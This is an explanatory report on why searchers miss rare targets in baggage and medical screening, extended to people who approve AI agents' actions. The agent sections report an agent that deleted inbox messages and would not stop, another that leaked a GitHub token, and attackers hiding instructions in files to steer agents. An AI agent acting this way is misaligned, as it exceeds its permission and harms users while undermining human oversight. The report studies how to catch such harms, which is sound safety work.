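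Two later studies tested bursts with professionals, one with cytologists who screen for cervical cancer and the other with newly trained airport screeners. Chen and Howe report that both groups became more willing to say a target was present, during the bursts and in the ordinary trials that followed, and that d′ also rose. They think d′ rose because rarity lowers it for only some kinds of image, so bursts can restore it only where it has fallen. They also note that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials.

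To make the effect last, Chen and Howe spread known targets through the whole search. They wanted to improve on the system at Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their version, only one person searched each image at first. People used the time this saved to search extra images, which always contained a target. Targets appeared on 4% of the ordinary images, and adding about 71 extra images for every 100 ordinary ones raised the overall prevalence to 44%. The experimenters told people why the extra images were there, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

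Chen and Howe tested the effect of adding images with known targets in two experiments, with 13 or 14 people doing the initial searches in each. When people looked for a faint T in visual noise, the added images probably raised both hits and false alarms, with only weak evidence of a higher d′. When they looked for blurred discs that imitated tumours, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial of the method.

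The comparison set a high standard, because one searcher with extra images had to outperform two searchers without them. It cannot show how much the extra images helped a single searcher. But it suggests that known targets can make people more lenient even when they know that most of the targets are fake.

### Threat image projection

Airports already insert fake targets through *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other threat to the image of a real passenger's bag. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, many countries require it, and airports use it to improve detection and identify screeners who miss too many targets. Becker and colleagues report that in the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

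Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that the screener sees one message if she finds the projected threat and another if she fails to report it within a certain time. She also gets a message if she raises an alarm over a bag with no projected threat. If she overlooks a real bomb, no message appears, because the system has a record only of the threats it added.

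Projection could also measure the miss rate for each threat type, which airports otherwise find hard to do, if screeners see enough projected examples of each. A screener who misses 6 of 20 projected bombs has a measured miss rate of 30%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

Some evidence suggests that projection improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that had not. But airports that adopt a new system may also differ from others in training or staffing. Screeners said the system made their work more engaging, which may have kept them more alert. The system's performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check how much detection improves or for which threats.

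Fake threats may also look unconvincing. A guide from CREST suggests that it may not yet be possible to make them realistic enough to change how common screeners think threats are. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta and his co-authors also warn that some projected images look artificial. A screener could learn to spot the signs of projection, such as an unnatural edge where a gun overlaps a shoe, and score well on the test images without getting better at finding real guns. The fake targets in Chen and Howe's first experiment looked exactly like the real ones, so a visible difference between fake and real threats may matter more than knowing that a threat is fake.

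The CREST guide also says that short bursts of projected threats work as well as threats scattered at random. Becker and colleagues compared these two approaches in the laboratory in the first of four experiments published in January 2026.

### One block or scattered trials

In that experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each completed two blocks of 250 real trials, with a T on 10% of them and no feedback. One of the blocks also contained 50 inserted trials. For 52 of the students, the inserted trials came together halfway through the block, and half of these trials had a T. For the other 50 students, the inserted trials were scattered among the real ones, and every inserted trial had a T.

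After each inserted trial, the display stayed on screen for three seconds. If it contained a T, a red circle appeared around the letter, with a message inviting the student to look at the image.

Students found more of the real Ts in the block with inserted trials, and the two arrangements helped about equally, even though the scattered version contained twice as many inserted Ts. Counting real and inserted trials together, a T appeared on 25% of trials in the scattered version and 17% in the other.

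False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. The students took longer to answer "absent" when the block included inserted trials (2.99 seconds on average, compared with 2.76 without them). A higher quitting threshold would explain both the longer searches and the extra hits. If that were the whole explanation, inserted Ts should also help people find targets that look nothing like a T.

### Testing one type more often than another

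The second experiment tested this with 160 students, who looked for a T and an O at the same time. Half of the twelve items in each display resembled a T and half an O, because the distractors were Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 15 of the 150 real trials in each block, a type prevalence of 10%. One block again added 50 test trials with feedback, scattered among the real trials and all containing a target.

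Becker and colleagues varied how they split the test trials between the two types. In these trials, some students saw only one type, some saw the types in a ratio of 80 to 20, and some saw both equally often. The researchers swapped the roles of T and O between students so that neither letter was always the one tested more often.

They measured the benefit as the hit rate on real trials in the block with tests minus the hit rate in the block without them. The table gives this benefit in standard deviations, along with each type's prevalence once the test trials are included:

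| Share of test trials showing the type | Type prevalence, real and test trials together | Benefit for that type (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The type that never appeared in the test trials did not benefit, and its slight fall in the table could easily be chance. The benefit was only just significant at 20%, and was reliably larger at 100% than at any other share. The dip between 50 and 80% probably means little, because Becker and colleagues combined the results for T and O in the equal condition, which gave them twice as many trials per person. More trials make scores less noisy, so the same benefit looks larger when measured in standard deviations.

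The test trials doubled overall prevalence from 20 to 40%, and students again searched for longer before answering "absent". Only the type that had become more common benefited, although both should have if people responded to the overall rate of targets. However, the untested type now appeared on 7.5% of all trials in the block instead of 10%, and this slight drop might have cancelled out a small gain from longer searches.

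### Eye movements during the tests

In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 items, with test trials split 80 to 20. The students missed 32.0% of the real targets without test trials and 24.4% with them.

The researchers divided the misses by whether students had looked at the target:

| Outcome, as a share of real trials with a target | Without test trials | With test trials |
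|---|---|---|
| Never looked at | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Looked at but not reported | 14.2% | 11.9% |
| All misses | 32.0% | 24.4% |

The second row is the difference between the other two. About 70% of the improvement came from targets that students would otherwise never have looked at. The fall in the second row was too small to distinguish from chance, so Becker and colleagues found no sign that students had relaxed their criterion for accepting an item as a target. With only 32 students, though, the researchers could have missed a modest change.

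Students did not look at more items either. In displays without a target, they inspected an average of 16.5 of the 24 items in one block and 16.8 in the other before they gave up. The time they took to answer "absent" did not change.

The order of the search changed. When O was tested more often, students looked at Qs more than Ls during about the first twelve fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot). The preference then faded, perhaps because they had already inspected most of the Qs. Compared with the block without tests, students also looked at fewer items before finding the frequently tested type, but not before finding the other type.

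This order mattered because people left about a third of the items uninspected, like the searcher who stopped after eight of twelve objects. Test trials with bombs could make her start with orange objects instead of blue ones. She would then find more bombs, but she might stop before reaching the knives.

Students in this experiment found slightly more targets of both types, including the seldom tested one, and the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. The eye movements are therefore better evidence of how test trials help than of how much more they help with one type than the other.

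### Separating feedback from frequency

A test trial with feedback shows the searcher another target and tells her whether she found it. In the fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues separated these two functions by giving only some of the 81 students feedback on test trials. The others had no way to tell a test trial from a real one. Students again searched for T and O among 12 items, with test trials split 80 to 20.

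Averaged over both groups, the miss rates on real trials were:

| Type | Without test trials | With test trials |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the tests | 29.5% | 21.1% |
| 20% of the tests | 33.1% | 30.1% |

Detection improved reliably only for the frequently tested type. The overall miss rate fell from 31.3% to 25.6%, but the gap in miss rates between the types grew from less than 4 percentage points to 9.

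The benefit of test trials did not differ reliably between students who received feedback and those who did not. Becker and colleagues conclude that test trials work mainly by making people think a particular type is more common. Without feedback, the experiment was an ordinary mixed search, with one type appearing on 27.5% of trials and the other on 12.5%.

The evidence that feedback adds any benefit is weaker than the paper suggests. Students in the feedback group missed fewer targets overall (24.9%, compared with 32.0%), but this average includes the block without test trials, in which nobody received feedback, so the groups may have differed in ability. In a separate analysis, detection of the seldom tested type improved only with feedback, but the reported p of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

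Feedback is still worth including because it shows people the targets they missed. Students who received no feedback missed about 30% of the targets in the test trials, and a target that goes unnoticed cannot make its type seem more common. If a screener is shown ten test bombs and misses three, feedback makes her aware of all ten instead of only seven.

False alarms barely changed in any of the four experiments, and Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that test trials raise sensitivity. But they acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or the criterion. Suppose that students in the fourth experiment raised false alarms on 1% of displays, half for each type. If the total rose to about 1.5%, a more lenient criterion alone could explain the whole improvement in finding the frequently tested type. That rise is less than one extra false alarm per student in the 120 real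 trials without a target, and it could easily have gone undetected. The eye movements are stronger evidence for better guidance, but in harder searches false alarms might also rise, as they did with the bursts in the 2007 experiment.

### Covering a long list of threats

The 2007 experiment could not show that the benefit depends on the type tested, because its bursts contained equal numbers of guns and knives, leaving neither type untested. The weapons in the bursts were not the same images as those in the ordinary trials, so people can benefit without having seen the exact object before. A picture of one knife may help them find another, but in Becker and colleagues' search, practice with Ts did not help people find Os.

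An airport would therefore need to project every type of threat it wants screeners to find, which quickly becomes difficult as the list grows. If each image contains at most one target, no more than eight types can each appear on 12.5% of images, and detection of a type shown at that rate barely improved in the second experiment. However, players of Airport Scanner did well with items that appeared in only a few percent of bags, so a type may not need such a high rate if no other type is much more common.

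Screeners already see many bottles in real bags, so projecting bombs and unusual weapons would reduce the imbalance between types, while projecting more bottles would increase it. The images chosen for each type also matter, because a set of similar bombs might guide attention only towards bombs of that kind.

Broader categories might make the list more manageable. Becker and colleagues suggest that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs could lead people to search for weapons in general, which would help them find weapons they had not been shown. The targets in their study shared almost no features, so a benefit was especially unlikely to spread from one to the other.

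Chen and Howe describe a result from another part of the 2007 paper that supports this idea. When people searched for any tool, adding a frequent tool helped them find a rare one, but a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared on 1%. According to Peltier and Becker's summary, however, only the bursts helped, so it is uncertain whether a frequent target helps people find a different, rare target in the same category.

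### Feedback on every case

Feedback on inserted targets seems to help, or at least do no harm, but giving it on every case can be harmful. In the July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift towards a stricter criterion at low prevalence was about 0.97 standard deviations larger with feedback after every trial than with no feedback. By their estimates, a further drop of 18 percentage points in prevalence would increase the shift by the same amount.

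The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 1.86. It also comes from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Caruso and colleagues left out more than half of the roughly 140 suitable comparisons because they could not obtain enough data. Feedback given only at the end of a block had no reliable effect, although all the evidence on this came from one publication.

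Feedback on every trial probably makes people stricter because they learn from it how rare targets are. In 1,000 trials with 20 targets, 980 of the messages follow displays without a target, and nearly all of them confirm that "absent" was correct. When feedback follows only the scattered test trials, every message concerns an added target, so searchers get no steady confirmation that the rest of the displays are empty.

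Experiments with false feedback support this explanation. In one described by Caruso and colleagues, the computer told people that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. They became more willing to answer "present" and found more rare targets. In another, summaries that exaggerated the number of missed cancers made people searching mammograms too ready to report one. Airports could hardly lie to screeners about missed bombs, but projected threats can make screeners expect targets more often without such a lie.

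Feedback about the search itself seems less useful. Becker and colleagues mention two studies in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People did not search more thoroughly, and the low-prevalence effect remained.

### When rare categories widen

Without feedback, people sometimes respond to rarity in the opposite way and accept more doubtful items as examples of the rare category. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. Caruso and colleagues trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Levari and colleagues, who asked people to sort items shown one at a time. In one task, the items were dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became scarcer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

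If a screener's idea of a knife widened in this way, she would raise more false alarms, such as reporting pens as knives, but she would also report some half-hidden knives she would otherwise dismiss.

The two tendencies seem to depend largely on feedback. When later researchers repeated the sorting task, people widened the rare category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) extended the comparison to a search for a T among Ls, with targets on 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and answered "absent" sooner when targets were rarer. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in either measure but made more false alarms when targets were rarer.

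Other tasks show weaker versions of the same pattern:

| Task | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting single items | Stricter | More lenient |
| Judging images of skin lesions | Stricter | Slightly more lenient |
| Identifying abnormal blood cells | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Detecting road hazards | More misses | No clear rise in misses |
| Finding a T among Ls | More misses | More false alarms |

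The blood-cell result held for both experts and novices. However, feedback does not fully explain why rare targets are missed, since Fleck and Mitroff found the usual rise in misses without it.

Cox suggests that people without feedback may believe they are missing targets, so they start to accept weaker evidence. With feedback, they know that targets are rare. This account could also explain why categories widen more clearly when people judge single items than when they search. Someone judging a single dot always looks at it, so her answer depends only on how broadly she defines the category. In a cluttered display, a searcher may never look at the knife she is supposed to find, and a broader definition of a knife cannot help her with that.

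None of these comparisons kept overall prevalence high while making one type rare. A screener who regularly finds bottles has less reason to suspect that she is missing things, even if she has not seen a bomb for months. If doubt widens a category, finding common targets could remove the doubt that would otherwise make her more willing to report a possible bomb. To test this, researchers would have to withhold feedback in a mixed search with a separate key for each target type and see whether false alarms increase for the rare type.

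## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can run commands, edit files or send messages to finish a task. An *approver* is a person who must allow or refuse an action that an agent proposes, much as a baggage screener decides whether a tray may pass. Both watch for several kinds of harm at once, and some kinds may be much rarer than others.

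Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally showed users each command or file change by default and waited for them to allow or deny it, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, an automated check would review actions instead in new sessions on three of its subscription plans, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves. An approver can tell very little from some commands about what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

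Approvers may have to notice very different harms in such requests:

| Harm | Request | What makes it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Delete old branches of a software project | The branches are on a shared server, and the user may have meant only her own copies |
| Exposing secrets | Upload a script to a code-sharing site | The script is confidential and the site is public |
| Exceeding permission | Assign a role so that someone can read bills | The role gives full control of the account |
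| Installing unsafe code | Install a software package | The package steals passwords |
| Deceiving a third party | Send an email to a supplier | The email says that an unpaid invoice has been paid |

The first two examples are based on cases in the same post, and the third is based on one in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The last two are made up.

### Two incidents reported in 2026

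*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Anthropic reports that in the other incident, its agent exposed an engineer's GitHub token by uploading it to an internal computer cluster. Such a token works like a password for code stored online. The company says the agent took more initiative than the user intended.

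In the first incident, the agent never asked the researcher for approval. In the second, Anthropic does not say whether anyone approved the upload. The incidents show that agents can cause both kinds of harm, but not how often people overlook either kind.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. An earlier post from the company gives 93%. If 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect approver would still approve 99%, so a high rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do not accept everything it proposes.

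To compare manual approval with an automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

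People would become less careful in this way if they learned that requests are almost always safe, but tiredness could have the same effect. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with its automated check. Anthropic gives no results by type of harm, so the 13.6% could combine good detection of some harms with almost no detection of others.

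Many users avoid deciding whether to approve actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the requests told them too little about what a command would do. Some reports involved both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners adjust their oversight to the risk and importance of the task. It cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

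### Results for different kinds of harm

Yan came closest to measuring detection by type. In this study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action:

| Action beyond the user's tasks | Share of people who approved it |
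|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

The rates are close together, apart from the one for the phone call, which probably seemed harmless. The difference between the deletion and the public post is five people. A participant could also approve an action without having overlooked it. For example, she could read and understand the request for insurance and decide that she wanted the insurance.

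*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared harms that approvers could see in the request with harms that depended on earlier steps. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approver can recognise the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file.

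Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They worked in four groups of 20, which saw different screens:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
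| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

If refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, the overall rates give a d′ of about 1.3 for the short description and 1.8 for the last screen. The criterion falls from about 0.8 to 0.2. People with more information were therefore better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and more willing to refuse. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance.

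On those two screens combined, people approved 32% of the unsafe requests whose harm depended on earlier steps and 21% of those whose harm was visible in the request. They missed the first kind more often even though it was twice as common (33% of all requests, compared with 17%). In this study, any advantage of being common was too small to make up for the harm being harder to see.

Other studies show that people also overlook problems in an agent's finished work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) secretly manipulated the agents that 303 people used in nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate or booking travel. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted the task raised the rate from 6% to 40% when people were writing a cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% when they were choosing transport. Li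 and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, which makes these percentages less certain.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers checked code written by an agent. Some of the code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. When they failed to fix it, they usually still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

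None of these researchers varied how often each type of harm appeared, and no published study seems to have done so for people who approve agents' actions. The differences between scenarios therefore cannot show whether approvers miss a harm more often because it is rare. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how common unsafe requests are overall, but that would not isolate the effect of one type being rarer than another.

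### From searching images to approving actions

The case for expecting approvers to miss rare harms has three premises:

1. Some harms appear in requests much less often than others.
2. Approvers learn how often each harm appears.
3. They then give rare harms less attention, or demand more evidence before refusing them.

Harms almost certainly differ in frequency, since agents perform some kinds of action far more often than others. But published accounts of incidents give examples without rates. The rarest harm may differ between programmers and office workers, and how harms rank by frequency may change when a company releases a new model. Attackers can steer an agent by hiding instructions in a file or web page that it reads, and they could choose a harm that approvers seldom see.

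Harmful requests are probably rare overall, unlike targets in most of the mixed search experiments. An approver who allows 97 of every 100 requests could easily develop a habit of allowing them. She would then miss the more common types of harm as well as the rare ones, so the low overall rate of harm may cause more misses than differences in how often each type occurs.

It is less certain that approvers learn how often each harm appears. Searchers learn from the targets they find and from feedback, but an approver gets little of either. She will probably notice a deleted file when she next needs it, but she may never find out that a password reached a public site. Her impression of how common a harm is will depend partly on how visible its effects are. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, so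 a careful review of the finished code would not correct this impression.

Feedback may also have only a brief effect. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Overall, programmers did about equally well before and after encountering a visible failure (39% and 40%), so the study is only weak evidence that failures briefly make people more careful.

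When harms are rare, an approver who gets no feedback might even count more things as harmful, as people did in some sorting tasks. If she suspects that she is missing leaks, she might start to refuse harmless uploads.

Some harms will be completely new to the approver. The elite players of Airport Scanner had encountered all 78 forbidden items, but she may have to recognise a form of attack that nobody has described to her. She cannot have learned from experience how often it occurs, and she has no mental template for it. If she misses it, that may be more because it is unfamiliar than because it is rarer than common harms.

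Even if approvers learn the frequencies, unequal attention may work differently with text. An approver can read all of a one-line command, so she is less likely to leave the harmful part unread than a searcher is to overlook part of a display. A long script is more like a crowded display. If she reads it mainly for deletions, she may skim past a line that sends a file elsewhere. If she finds a deletion, she may overlook a second harm, as searchers sometimes miss a second target after finding the first. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a related problem in people who supervised agents operating websites. They had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and some said they often missed actions.

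The idea that people apply a stricter criterion to rare types transfers more easily to approvers, because people missed rare targets disproportionately even in rapid streams that showed them every picture. But recognising a harmful command depends much more on context than recognising a gun does. The command that deletes a folder is the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a thesis. Anthropic notes that the same code upload can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes. An approver may see hundreds of harmless uploads for every leak, so she has good reason to treat the next upload as harmless. Researchers would therefore have to control how often each kind of command is safe and how often it is harmful.

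When a harm builds up over several steps, the request may not contain any evidence of it. An approver cannot tell from the file's name that it contains raw invoice rows, however carefully she reads the request to email the auditor. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. Some misses that look like inattention may result from uninformative requests.

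The search experiments therefore make it plausible that approvers will miss a harm more often when it is rare, but they don't show how much more often. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same kinds of request, 10% of them harmful. In one group, 9% of all requests would delete shared data and 1% would expose a secret. In the other, these rates would be reversed. With 50 people per group and 200 requests per person, each group would see its rare harm 100 times in total. If people missed each harm more often when it was rare, the result could not be explained by one harm being easier to spot than the other.

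### Four proposals

The search experiments suggest several ways to protect against rare harms, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on a mix of rare and common harmful requests.

**Scoring detection by type** would show whether a good average hides a high miss rate for one type. Anthropic reports that its classifier, a model that judges each action in place of a person, missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The combined miss rate is about 6.3%, which would conceal the much worse result on the real actions. Anthropic's default settings contain more than twenty rules for actions to block, so a full breakdown could easily have twenty rows.

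**Test requests for each type** could use the method from Anthropic's study, in which only the text of a request changes. As with test targets in image search, the benefit might be limited to the types tested, so an organisation would have to test every type on its list. Suppose an approver receives 100 requests a day and 2% of them are tests. With 20 types, she would see a test of each type about once every ten working days, which may be too seldom to keep her alert to it. More tests would take more of her time and might make her refuse more safe requests.

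The test requests would also have to fit the agent's task. If an agent has spent an hour correcting spelling, a request to delete a database stands out because it is unrelated, and approvers could learn to look for unrelated requests instead of harmful ones. To test the invoice example, someone would have to invent the earlier steps as well as the final request.

Separate reviewers or automated checks could each concentrate on fewer harms. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outside messages do not all need the same oversight, but that designers should explicitly decide what each one needs. Human specialists would avoid some of the difficulty of searching for several types, as specialist baggage screeners would, but a rare harm would still be rare for them. Adding people may not help much either. *Managing Cognitive Bias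 in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who all see the same low rate of positive cases may tend to make the same mistakes.

In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did equally well throughout a session. The testers were a poor backup, refusing only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

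But software can also be worse at detecting some types than others. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that detected 95% of violations that were visible in the request and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. Detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell to 64% when the monitor had only part of the record.

Separate checks also accumulate false alarms. Anthropic's classifier applies all of its rules together and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If 20 separate checks each had that error rate and erred independently, together they would wrongly block 7.7% of ordinary actions (1 − 0.996²⁰). Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the cases where the software lacks evidence, with an explanation of what is missing. That person would then have fewer requests to review and, if a larger share of them were harmful, would be less likely to start approving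 everything by habit.

Requiring a named reason for each refusal would let an organisation count false alarms by type and calculate sensitivity for each type. It would also help the agent, since *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish denying a single action from ruling out a whole approach. But, as with naming the target in image search, it wouldn't help when someone has noticed nothing wrong, because they would still press "allow".

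Asking people to think about the types in advance may not help either. In Yan's study, another group of 35 people first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the agent's requests to take actions that went beyond the user's tasks, compared with 40% in the group that set no rules. The comparison is imperfect because people's rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan recruited some of the group that set rules after random assignment had ended.

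An approver could instead answer a yes-or-no question about each harm before allowing an action. The image-search checklist took almost 0.9 seconds per item. At that speed, twenty questions would add about 18 seconds to each request, or half an hour per 100 requests. Questions about a command's consequences would probably take longer than questions about whether a picture contains a chair.

### The cost of measuring each type

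To score detection by type, an organisation needs enough tests of each one. Suppose that an approver correctly refuses all 60 test requests that would expose a secret. Her true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the tests are independent, her chance of making no mistakes is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

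The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that she misses fewer than about 5% of such requests. To reach the same conclusion for 20 types, it would need 20 × 60 = 1,200 tests. These would take her 11 hours at 33 seconds each, the median time with the last of Hossain and colleagues' screens. If 2 of her 100 daily requests were tests, completing them all would take 600 working days, and both she and the agent might have changed considerably by then.

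The 1,200 tests are enough only if she makes no mistakes. A single miss in the 60 tests of one type raises the upper limit on her miss rate for that type to about 7.7%, and she would need 93 tests with only that one miss to lower it to 5%. An approver whose true miss rate is 2% has a 30% chance of completing 60 tests without a miss. The 95% confidence also applies to each type separately. To be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 5% of every type, she would need 117 tests of each under a simple correction, or 2,340 in total.

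Independent tests are also hard to write. Sixty versions of the same delete command mostly test whether she recognises that command, and she will expect it after the first few. Good results with commands that delete local files may not apply to deletions through a website. No number of tests can measure how well she would recognise a harm that the test writers have not thought of.

An organisation could share the work by giving each of 60 approvers one test of each type, so that each person completes only 20 tests. The results would show the group's average miss rate, but not whether a particular person misses every leak. Anthropic's study had nearly enough people for this. If it had divided its 1,053 dangerous commands equally among 20 types, each type would have had about 53 tests, enough to measure a miss rate near 86% to within about nine percentage points.

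Finding a serious weakness takes far fewer tests than ruling one out. If an approver misses half of the requests that expose secrets, five tests have a 97% chance of revealing at least one miss. An organisation could start with five tests of each type, or 100 in total, and add automated checks or clearer requests wherever approvers do badly. It would need the longer series only for types where it plans to rely on a person's judgement.
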